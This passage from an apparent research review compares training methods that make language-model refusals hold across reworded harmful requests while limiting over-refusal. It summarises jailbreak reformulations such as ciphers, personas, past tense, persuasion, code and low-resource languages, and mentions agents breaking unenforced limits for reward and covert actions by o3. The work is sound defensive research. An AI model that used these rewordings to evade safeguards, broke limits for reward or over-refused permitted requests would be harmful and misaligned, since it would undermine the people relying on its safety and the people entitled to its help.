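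A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting it to a probability. A positive score means that the model leans toward refusing. For *K* versions of one request with average score *s̄*, training adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

variance loss = (1/*K*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²,

anchor loss = max(0, *m* − *s̄*) if the request is harmful, or max(0, *m* + *s̄*) if it is harmless,

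total loss = fine-tuning loss + *λ*(variance loss + *γ* × anchor loss).

The margin *m* sets how strongly the model should lean toward refusing or answering. Suppose three forms of a request to reverse "lamp" score 4, 1 and −2, so the model leans toward refusing two and answering one. The scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. With a margin of 2, the anchor loss is 2 − 1 = 1. With the experiments' settings of *λ* = 0.3 and *γ* = 1, the variance and anchor loss would add 0.3 × (6 + 1) = 2.1 to the total loss.

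The variance loss rewards giving all three forms of a request the same score, and the anchor loss rewards scoring harmful and harmless requests differently. If all three forms of a harmful request scored −2, the model would be about to reverse the word every time. The variance would be zero, but the anchor loss would be 4. If the model refused everything with a score of 4, the variance would again be zero, but the anchor loss on a harmless request would be 6.

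The experiments support this. With the variance loss alone, Qwen refused 51% of reworded harmful requests and 75% of the harmless ones. With the anchor loss alone, it refused 51% and 49%. With both losses, it refused 46.7% of reworded harmful requests, up from 22.1% before training, and its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 25.7% to 17.4%. None of the other defenses tested on Qwen improved both figures.

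Other results make the gain in sensitivity less certain. Qwen's refusals of XSTest's safe requests rose from 11% to 16%. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B the pattern reversed: OR-Bench refusals rose by 8 and 12 percentage points, and XSTest refusals fell by about 2. Four other combinations of margin and anchor weight on Qwen all raised OR-Bench over-refusal above its original level, to between 29% and 61%. The researchers had fixed the successful setting beforehand rather than picking it for its result, but other developers might struggle to find an equally good one for their own models.

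The average for harmful requests also conceals a problem with the judge.

| Rewording of harmful requests | Original Qwen | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple cipher | 10.2 | 91.4 | 97.3 |
| Logical argument | 0.0 | 23.2 | 9.3 |
| Misrepresented purpose | 0.2 | 59.3 | 20.9 |
| Slang | 49.5 | 75.2 | 56.1 |
| Technical terms | 50.5 | 69.5 | 49.8 |

The cipher accounts for about 17 of A-GCRT's 25 percentage points of improvement. But when GPT-4o judged the same models, the original Qwen had already refused 97.7% of the requests in cipher. Qwen probably couldn't read them and wrote nonsense, which SORRY-Bench's rules count as a refusal. GPT-4o's judgments still showed some improvement on every form and a similar drop in over-refusal, but average refusal rose only from 48% to 59%, a gain of 11 points instead of 25. WIFA-Boost's improvement depends less on the cipher, since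 its average refusal rate on the other four forms rose from 25% to 57%.

Both methods also reduced general ability in some models. Qwen's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 89% to 83% with WIFA-Boost and 84% with A-GCRT, and Llama's fell by a similar amount. Mistral, which began at only 50%, improved slightly with WIFA-Boost and by 7 points with A-GCRT.

### Tying recognition to refusal

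Training can also act on activations directly. *HARC* does this, but first examines where refusal breaks down. It uses harmful requests that had obtained harmful answers after being reformulated in one of three ways, and measures the harmfulness direction at the end of each request and the refusal direction just before the answer. It then measures both again in the answer, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens.

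Measurements in the answer needed new directions, and computing them required examples of harmful answers. The models don't normally write such answers, so the researchers erased the refusal direction to obtain them. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reformulation | Harmfulness in the request | Refusal before the answer | Both, during the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | high | low | high |
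| Rewritten scenario | below the harmless level | high | high |
| Code | near the harmless level | near the harmless level | moderate |

With a persona, the model seems to detect the harm but not act on it. With a rewritten scenario, it seems not to detect the harm until it starts writing, and with code it detects the harm only partly even then. The researchers conclude that a model can detect harmful content as it produces it, too late to change its response. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern for code, but its readings for persona and rewritten requests differed less from those for plain harmful requests.

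Chang and colleagues objected that a harmfulness direction can mostly reflect the last token, and this could affect the readings at the end of the request. The harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, and a request in code probably ends differently from either. The readings in the answer are less vulnerable because they are averaged over 32 tokens, though harmful answers may also share typical openings.

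HARC then fine-tunes the model so that both directions are active on harmful requests and neither is active on harmless ones. Let *p* be the cosine similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction, and *q* the same for the refusal direction. The coupling loss is

max(0, *m* − *p*) + max(0, *m* − *q*) for a harmful request,

max(0, *p*) + max(0, *q*) for a harmless one.

The margin *m* is 0.5. A persona request with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training increases the refusal signal. The same loss applies to activations during the answer. One further term trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and another keeps its predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's.

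The researchers compared HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data, which included none of the reworded test requests. GPT-4o scored how harmful the answers were, and the table converts its average score to a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the percentage of XSTest's safe requests refused.

| Model | Training | Persuasion | Rewritten scenario | Code | Safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
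| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 10.9 |
| | ordinary | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 23.9 |
| | HARC | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 9.1 |
| | ordinary | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 33.9 |
| | HARC | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 2.6 |

Ordinary training made Llama nearly as robust to persuasion and rewriting as HARC did, so coupling isn't necessary for that kind of transfer. But ordinary training more than doubled over-refusal in both models and made their answers to code more harmful, while HARC improved on the original models in every column.

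Most of the reduction in over-refusal seems to come from a simpler part of the method, the term that preserves the model's behavior on harmless conversations. Adding only this term reduced Llama's refusals of safe requests from 23.9% to 6.5%. Adding the coupling loss then reduced the average harm score on the three reformulations from 0.23 to 0.12.

Code remained the weak point, since harmful requests in code still had activations like those of harmless requests after training. The researchers argue that such requests barely align with either direction, so the coupling loss has little to amplify. This argument doesn't fit their formula, because a cosine similarity changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, and a harmful request with *p* = *q* = 0 has a large loss. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained few or no harmful requests in code, so the loss hardly ever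 acted on them. The researchers propose including such requests when computing the directions, which seems sensible either way, but adding them to the training data might help more.

HARC didn't teach the models to refuse code in general. On a set of harmless programming problems, Llama solved 61% after training, compared with 62% before, and Qwen improved from 64% to 68%. In larger models, HARC reduced the harm score for code from 0.69 to 0.24 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.63 to 0.44 in Qwen2.5-72B, but over-refusal rose slightly on XSTest. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

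### Training without the refusal signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, took nearly the opposite approach to HARC. ReFAT removes the refusal direction from a model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse on other evidence. They had found that four different ways of bypassing refusals all shifted activations away from this direction, and that restoring it made the models refuse again in most cases, so removing it imitates many reformulations at once.

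With ℓ again measuring how improbable the model finds the desired reply, the loss is roughly

*p* ℓ(harmful request with the direction removed, refusal) + (1 − *p*) ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer).

Here *p* is the probability of removing the direction on a given example. Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four training steps because training changes the activations. The method needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. An older method that searches for successful prompts at each step needs over 2,500 times as many.

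The table shows results on harmful requests that another model had reworded, and on 100 safe requests from XSTest.

| Model | Unsafe compliance: original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT | Safe requests answered: original | After ReFAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 | 89.2 | 88.7 |

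ReFAT improved invariance considerably with little loss of sensitivity, but the training data included 150 other XSTest requests, so the models had already been trained on the kind of harmless request used to test them.

Ordinary refusal training hardly helped Llama here, yet it worked very well against the same kind of rewording in the HARC experiments. The two studies used different data, models and tests. The HARC researchers tested with a fixed set of reworded requests, whereas Yu and colleagues had the other model keep revising each request in response to the trained model's answers. A fixed set probably makes training look more effective than it is.

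ReFAT also failed to stop the trained Llama from giving harmful answers to some prompts that led it to reply in Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues point out that they computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied ones. Training on an internal signal avoids the need to list every form a prompt can take, but the examples used to find the signal also come in particular forms.

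### Forms that nobody listed

A model can behave consistently across seven forms by learning seven separate rules, so researchers need to test it on forms absent from training to find out whether it has learned something more general. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* tests 15 such forms. The table gives average unsafe compliance on all 15 and on the past tense alone.

| Model | Original: all 15 | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT | Original: past tense | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
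| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 29.0 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.5 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 25.5 |

The forms in this average may be less new than they appear, because several ask the model to adopt a persona, as two of the training forms do. The past tense is a better test, since none of the seven training forms involves tense. All three models improved on it, though Mistral improved least. Results got worse on some unlisted forms. Llama's unsafe compliance on a cipher-based form rose from 1.5% to 9% with WIFA-Boost and to 7% with A-GCRT.

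Invariance did improve beyond the listed forms, but the researchers didn't test the models on harmless questions in the unlisted forms, so the models may partly have learned to refuse any elaborate or indirect request.

Other work trains models more generally to treat a reworded prompt as they treat the plain one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training a model to match its answers across the two prompts with training it to match its activations. Matching answers gave stronger protection against reworded harmful requests, but matching activations barely changed how often the model refused harmless ones.

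The comparison can give a different result for other failures. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports tests of sycophancy, in which a user's suggestion sways the model toward a wrong answer. For kinds of suggestion not used in training, matching answers left 78% of the original effect and matching activations left 4%, averaged over five models. Matching activations may therefore work better on cues that training didn't include, at least when the cue is an extra remark that the model should ignore.

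Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, blame poor transfer on fixed training answers, which they say lead models to memorise the listed forms. In their method, the model being trained writes its own answer to a reworded request. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that answer as a reply to the plain request. For each token, the training signal is

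log P(token | reworded request), from the model in training, minus log P(token | plain request), from the frozen copy.

If the model in training gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 after a disguised request for a reversal, and the frozen copy gives it 0.01 after the plain request, the difference in log probability is log 50, or about 3.9. Training then makes "Sure" less likely after the disguised request. Because the model learns from answers it would give itself, the signal changes as its behavior does.

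Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model to find new rewordings that worked against each defended model. Their method resisted about 99% of attempts on harmful tasks that weren't in the training data, compared with 87% for ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers. Because the attacker could invent rewordings, this is stronger evidence than a fixed test about how the defense handles wordings that weren't listed in advance.

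But the training pairs for this experiment contained only harmful requests, so they didn't teach the model when it should answer a similar rewording. One published example pairs a request for a phishing script with a request for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. The trained model refused both, which is correct if the scene would work as a real script. If it wouldn't, the requests are different tasks, and training the model to treat them alike makes it less sensitive to the difference between them.

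### Limits that carry over to new wordings

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied stated permissions instead of refusal, but with an unusually clean test of both properties. He trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that completes jobs in simulated workplaces. In one workplace, the agent earns more reward by making more requests to an outside service, but its instructions set a limit on those requests. The software doesn't enforce the limit, so the agent can do more useful work by breaking the rule.

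One version of the agent learned from the work reward alone. Another lost one point of reward if it broke any rule during the job:

reward = value of work − *I*, where *I* is 1 after any violation and 0 otherwise.

The penalty depends on what the agent did, which a program can check exactly. Unlike training on sample refusals, training with this penalty rewards the agent for reacting to a particular phrase in the instructions only if that reaction keeps the agent within the rules.

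Shen then gave the agents 24 new jobs, with the limit set at various levels and stated in two equivalent wordings. He counted violations that earned more than any rule-abiding strategy could. Under the stricter limits, the original model committed 10 in 288 attempts, the agent trained on work alone committed 135, and the agent trained with the penalty committed 1. Wording made almost no difference. The agent trained on work alone committed 68 of its violations under the original wording and 67 under the paraphrase.

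The penalty didn't make the agent generally more cautious. When Shen raised the limit and left the job unchanged, the agent used the extra allowance as permitted in 94 of 96 attempts. The agent trained on work alone did so equally often, and the original model did so in 52. Most studies of refusal lack this kind of sensitivity test, in which only the permission changes.

The learned limit also carried over to a new scope. In training, one limit covered all of the agent's accounts. In another test, each account had its own limit, which the agent couldn't transfer. The agent trained with the penalty committed 3 profitable violations in 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the original model and 75 for the agent trained on work alone. Including unprofitable violations, it still broke the rule 15 times.

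The agents had trained only on jobs with limited resources. Transfer was weaker when the rules became more complex or the kind of work changed. In the table, a safe completion means the agent finished the job without breaking a rule.

| New kind of job | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for evidence change during the job | 43 of 64 | 34 of 64 | 57 of 64 |
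| The same, with permissions that also change | 27 of 64 | 29 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Changing evidence rules, in a public-services setting | 13 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 22 of 48 |

The agent trained with the penalty did best each time, but it still failed on 44% of attempts when both evidence rules and permissions changed. The public-services jobs changed only the descriptions and tool names, not the underlying rules. The agent completed 46% of them safely, compared with 83% or more in three other settings with the same rules, so wording still mattered when the rules were harder to follow.

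Transfer from one kind of work to another was weaker still. Shen trained agents only on software repair, where the rules concern test reports, and then tested them on dividing up a limited budget. On new budget jobs, the rate of profitable violations was 45% for the agent trained on work alone and 27% for the one trained with the penalty. The original model's rate was 32%, so most of the difference came from avoiding the increase caused by training on work alone. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break rules also only partly reduced violations. On the jobs with an outside service, such an agent broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for one that continued training without the penalty.

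A developer could use the same kind of penalty to enforce the ban on reversing words, since a program can check whether an answer contains the reversed word. Nobody has an equally reliable program for deciding whether an answer helps with fraud, so a judge model would have to supply the penalty. If that judge responded to wording, the trained model could learn to do so too.

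## Training models to restate the request, reason and judge the answer

Developers can delay deciding whether to refuse until the task is clear, instead of using matched examples or internal signals to extend refusal to new forms of request. The model can restate the request or reason about it before deciding, or the developer can judge the answer rather than the request.

### Rewriting the request

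Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that handles each input in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. The main model responds to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user gets that refusal.
3. If it doesn't refuse, the main model responds to the original input, and the user gets that response.

Under the reversal rule, the model would restate a question about the value of `"lamp"[::-1]` as "Reverse the word 'lamp'" and refuse. It would restate a question about `"lamp".upper()` as a request for capitals and answer the original question.

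Let *C*(*x*) be the rewritten version of request *x*. If *C* turns every request for the same task into the same sentence, then

*R*(*C*(*x*)) = *f*(*t*(*x*)) for some function *f*,

even if *R* itself tracks words. A model that refuses whenever it meets "reverse" would now refuse the request in French or code too, because the rewriter has put the word back in. It would still refuse to explain a car's reverse gear, since rewriting does nothing for sensitivity.

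Broomfield and colleagues tested the guardrail with GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the main model. They used harmful and harmless requests as images, in the two forms that had most often drawn harmful answers from GPT-4o. They compared the guardrail with NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia tool that uses a language model to screen the conversation. The figures are percentages.

| System | Unsafe compliance | Harmless requests refused |
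| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 44 | 13 |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 7 | 42 |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6 | 17 |
| Rewriting check alone (steps 1 and 2) | 14 | 6 |

The full guardrail gives a harmful answer only if both the rewriting check and GPT-4o's own refusal fail. If they failed independently, both would fail in about 6% of cases (0.14 × 0.44), which matches the rate in the table. The rewriting check therefore seems to work about as well on the requests that GPT-4o wrongly answers as on the rest.

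This also helps explain the original failures. GPT-4o evidently understood most of these requests, since it could restate them in plain English and then refuse them. But it had not learned to refuse them reliably in their unusual form, as mismatched generalization predicts. The instruction to state the core intent may also have made the model examine the requests more closely than usual.

The design can't reduce over-refusal, because a request that passes the check still reaches the main model in its original form. That is a real drawback, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of the harmless requests in these forms, apparently because of the form. Passing on the plain version would avoid this, but the main model wouldn't receive any detail the rewriter had dropped.

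Rewriting also fails if the rewriter misreads a harmful request as harmless, because the check then passes the request. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the main model, which avoids the weakness of small filters that Ball and colleagues' theorem describes. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* trains the model to restate requests itself, so the model needs no separate rewriter.

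### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model to interpret a request and check it against a policy in its written reasoning, which OpenAI used for o1 and other o-series models. Training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but not safe. Developers give this model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and it writes its reasoning about the policy, then an answer. They delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a second model, which is given the policy, rates highly.

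In ordinary refusal training, the model has to infer the rule from examples, but here the training text includes the rule. A model learning the ban on temperature conversion would practise writing that the policy forbids converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, then checking whether the user had asked for that. It could still learn to write that the user wanted a conversion whenever the word "Fahrenheit" appeared in the request, so examples near the boundary still matter. But to refuse a question about Daniel Fahrenheit, it would have to write something plainly false about the question.

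In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for help hiding payments from the police, writing the request in a simple letter code. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request and writes it out in English, the form that refusal training covers best. It then identifies the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of the policy training, because o1 is also a stronger model that reasons before it answers. In the accompanying technical paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as models that are "right for the right reasons". They found that training on sample reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined it.

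The most direct test of that aim is to leave encoded and non-English requests out of safety training and see whether the model still refuses them. OpenAI says its method "enables strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. Its announcement gives no figures and doesn't list which forms of request were left out of training, so the claim alone is weak evidence that refusal depends on the task rather than the wording.

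o1-preview often failed on past-tense requests, but the later o3 resisted them better. The blog post *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that the tested rewordings were designed against models that don't reason this way, so users may find new ones that target the reasoning itself.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI later used the method to teach o3 and o4-mini a general rule against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding task-relevant information. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. One written rule can evidently change behavior in many situations, but these evaluations didn't test refusal or rewording.

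### Reasoning learned from plain requests

Wang and colleagues published the figures that OpenAI's announcement lacks, for smaller models with known training data. They also offer an explanation of why bare refusals carry over so poorly, using a standard result about systems that meet data unlike their training data:

error on new forms ≤ error on training forms + *d* + *λ*.

Here error means unsafe compliance, *d* is the distance between the model's activations for the two kinds of request, and *λ* is error that training can't remove. Training on a few hundred examples brings the first term close to zero. But a model can learn to write "I'm sorry" after plain harmful requests without representing past-tense ones similarly, so *d* can stay large, as the plot of activations suggested.

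The formula sets only an upper limit on the error, so a large *d* allows failures but doesn't guarantee them. Wang and colleagues also judged *d* from a plot rather than calculating it, so their explanation is consistent with the evidence but not proven.

The published version of the paper is named after their remedy, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. The researchers had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning for each harmful request, with guidelines to reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. They kept only reasoning that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. As in OpenAI's method, they removed the guidelines from the prompts before fine-tuning.

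The table compares this method with training on bare refusals that GPT-4o also wrote for the same requests. Both methods used 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. The figures show how often, in percent, two sizes of Llama 3.1 complied unsafely.

| Form of the harmful request | 8B, bare refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, bare refusals | 70B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
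| Plain | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Prompts that users shared online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

Refusal learned from plain requests can therefore extend much further than bare refusals suggest. But both reasoning models still complied with over a sixth of past-tense requests on a single attempt, and the larger model did no better on these than the smaller one.

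Writing out reasoning wasn't enough by itself. Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to an 8B model trained on a smaller set, and tested it on the prompts shared online.

| Training | Unsafe compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Bare refusals | 31.5% |
| Reasoning | 30% |
| Reasoning, with reflection and a safety score | 11% |
| The same, with an answer based on the score | 4.5% |

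In one published example, the model with reflection called a draft extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0, and then produced the harmful answer anyway. Its written output shows the gap between recognising harm and refusing that others have looked for in activations. The last step of training closed much of this gap by making the model practise acting on its own verdict.

A model that has learned to reason from guidelines can also use new ones. Wang and colleagues tested models on requests that another model had repeatedly revised to get an answer. The 70B reasoning model complied with 58% of them, but with only 4% after the researchers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt. Compliance by the model trained on bare refusals fell only from 94% to 84%. The researchers wrote the guideline after studying the failures, so it probably suits this test unusually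 well.

Training on activations can also produce this kind of transfer. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the written-reasoning method lowered unsafe compliance from 21% to 6% on past-tense requests and from 32% to 26% on persuasive ones. Two methods that train on activations both reached 2% on past-tense requests, and reached 4% and 2% on persuasive ones. Each of these two methods used its own training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from working on activations.

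The main gap in this evidence is how the trained models respond to harmless requests with alarming words. Wang and colleagues checked that their models could still write code, solve mathematics problems and use tools, but those tests contain few such requests. In Fu and colleagues' tests, two other kinds of safety-reasoning training made models refuse many harmless requests, so some of the gain in Wang and colleagues' table could come from the same kind of caution.

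### Reasoning in another language

Reasoning can also depend on surface form. Developers often train models to reason in the user's language, so a model trained to reason about safety in English may have to reason in Hindi when it gets a Hindi request. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* argues that safety training on English reasoning alone prepares the model for a format it won't always use. In BlueDot Impact's experiments, translating the sample reasoning as well as the requests helped. The explanation is plausible, but BlueDot Impact calls it an interpretation, not a proof.

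If that explanation is right, a model that reasons still needs varied training data. A model that first translated every request into English could avoid the mismatch, as the rewriting guardrail does, if it translated well.

Some open models still have a large safety gap between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models gave unsafe answers to translated harmful requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. Llama gave unsafe answers most often in English, so a developer couldn't have predicted even the direction of the gap from English results.

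The base model may also limit what training on reasoning can achieve. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in models trained this way to the base model. If so, a model can learn the policy and how to reason about it but still sometimes act on tendencies it had before this training.

### Learning the reasons behind a rule

A policy lists what to refuse, but a model might apply a rule to more cases if it also learned why the rule exists. A developer could explain that the ban on reversing words protects a puzzle whose answers are all reversed words. A model that understood this would have a reason to refuse a reversal in code, because the code would give away the answer, as plain English would.

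Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional dilemmas. Misbehavior on that test fell almost to zero, although giving advice and acting are different tasks. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

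As with the temperature rule, training on near copies of a test can teach a model surface features, while training on advice about varied dilemmas gives it less to copy and more reasoning to learn. But Kutasov and colleagues studied a model's own conduct, and their findings may not apply to refusing a user's reworded request.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had less encouraging results. It compared two models given extra midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces an assistant. One was trained on documents favouring aligned behavior and the other on documents favouring misaligned behavior. The two differed on tests close to the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar. In ordinary chat, both kinds of document raised alignment above that of a model with no extra midtraining, by similar amounts. On tests of agents,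 neither made a detectable difference.

The chat result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that models absorb the reasons in a text. If documents with opposite messages have the same effect, the message probably didn't cause it. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and hopes other kinds of midtraining will generalize better.

The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's most striking result came from training a model to give advice, while OpenAI's came from training on documents. Giving advice requires a model to apply a reason to a particular case, which reading documents doesn't. But this difference can't fully explain the results, because Anthropic also found benefits from documents. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's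 character often affect it only in narrow contexts. The success with ethical advice therefore looks like a promising exception.

### Rewarding safe answers

All these methods still require the model to classify the request. OpenAI's older policy on illicit behavior made this explicit. It required models to refuse a prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled a request for it. o3 may have been applying that policy faithfully when it answered a fireworks question in neutral wording and refused it in suspicious wording. More careful reasoning wouldn't fix this, because the rule itself is about how a prompt looks.

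An answer is usually tied more closely to the task than a prompt is, because two requests share a task when the same answers satisfy both. A request to reverse "lamp" can come in French, code or index notation, but the correct answer is always "pmal". Someone judging answers therefore has to recognise only the result, rather than every form the request can take. Models may have the same advantage, since in the HARC experiments the signal of harm sometimes appeared only after the model had begun to answer.

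Yuan and colleagues used this idea in training GPT-5. Their method, safe-completion training, keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

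*r* = *h* × *s*.

The table applies this to "Reverse the word 'lamp'", with invented scores.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "pmal" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A refusal that offers to put the word in capitals | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a question about a car's reverse gear, a full explanation would score 1 on both measures, while a bare refusal would still get only 0.1. The same formula therefore discourages unsafe compliance and over-refusal without anyone having to label the request as harmful or harmless.

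Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and was about as safe as the refusal-trained model when the intent was clearly good or bad. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

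GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method.

Human reviewers reached similar verdicts. Three to five of them compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The helpfulness rows don't add up to 100% because reviewers could declare a tie.

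| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, while helpfulness rose by roughly half a point on a four-point scale.

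The safe-completion model gained just over one point in helpfulness on malicious requests, but this could come mostly from more informative refusals. The automatic grader gives a bare refusal a score of 1 and a refusal with some safety advice a 2. More informative refusals are better for the user, but they are little evidence of how well the model identifies the task.

None of these comparisons tests invariance, because they don't present the same request in several forms. When GPT-5 got the neutral fireworks question, it withheld the technical details that o3 had supplied and suggested asking a licensed professional. Yuan and colleagues don't show GPT-5's answer to the suspicious version. A proper test would give each model both versions many times and compare how much usable detail the answers contained.

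OpenAI's new policy also deliberately lets wording affect the response. The test is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier, but the model must also refuse if the user states a wish to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable. Two users asking for the same general facts can therefore get different responses. This is correct behavior if the task includes the user's purpose, but if the task is defined more narrowly by the answer, it is a failure of invariance that OpenAI has chosen to accept.

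### Answers that are as hard to read as prompts

Judging answers loses its advantage when the user also chooses an unfamiliar form for the answer, because the judge then has to recognize the task in that form. A reversed word looks much the same whatever language surrounds it, but instructions for fraud can be written in Tajik or as code. Broomfield and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 84% of one set of requests when asked to reply in Welsh, and 33% in Tamil. Some of that difference may be due to the model's weaker Tamil, since unusable answers counted as safe.

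A judge that is weak in a language can also give the wrong reward during training. If it misses harmful advice in Tajik, it may give the answer a high safety score, and training will make such answers more likely. Translating answers into English before scoring them would help, although the translation could lose the detail that made an answer dangerous.

Short answers cause a different problem, because a reply such as "yes" can't be judged without the question. OpenAI's reward models therefore read the prompt along with the answer, which exposes them to the prompt's wording again. A reward model that had learned to penalize suspicious wording could score the same answer as safe after one version of a prompt and unsafe after another, and GPT-5 would then learn to respond differently to the two versions. Developers can check for this by pairing one fixed answer with several equivalent prompts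 and seeing whether the safety score changes.
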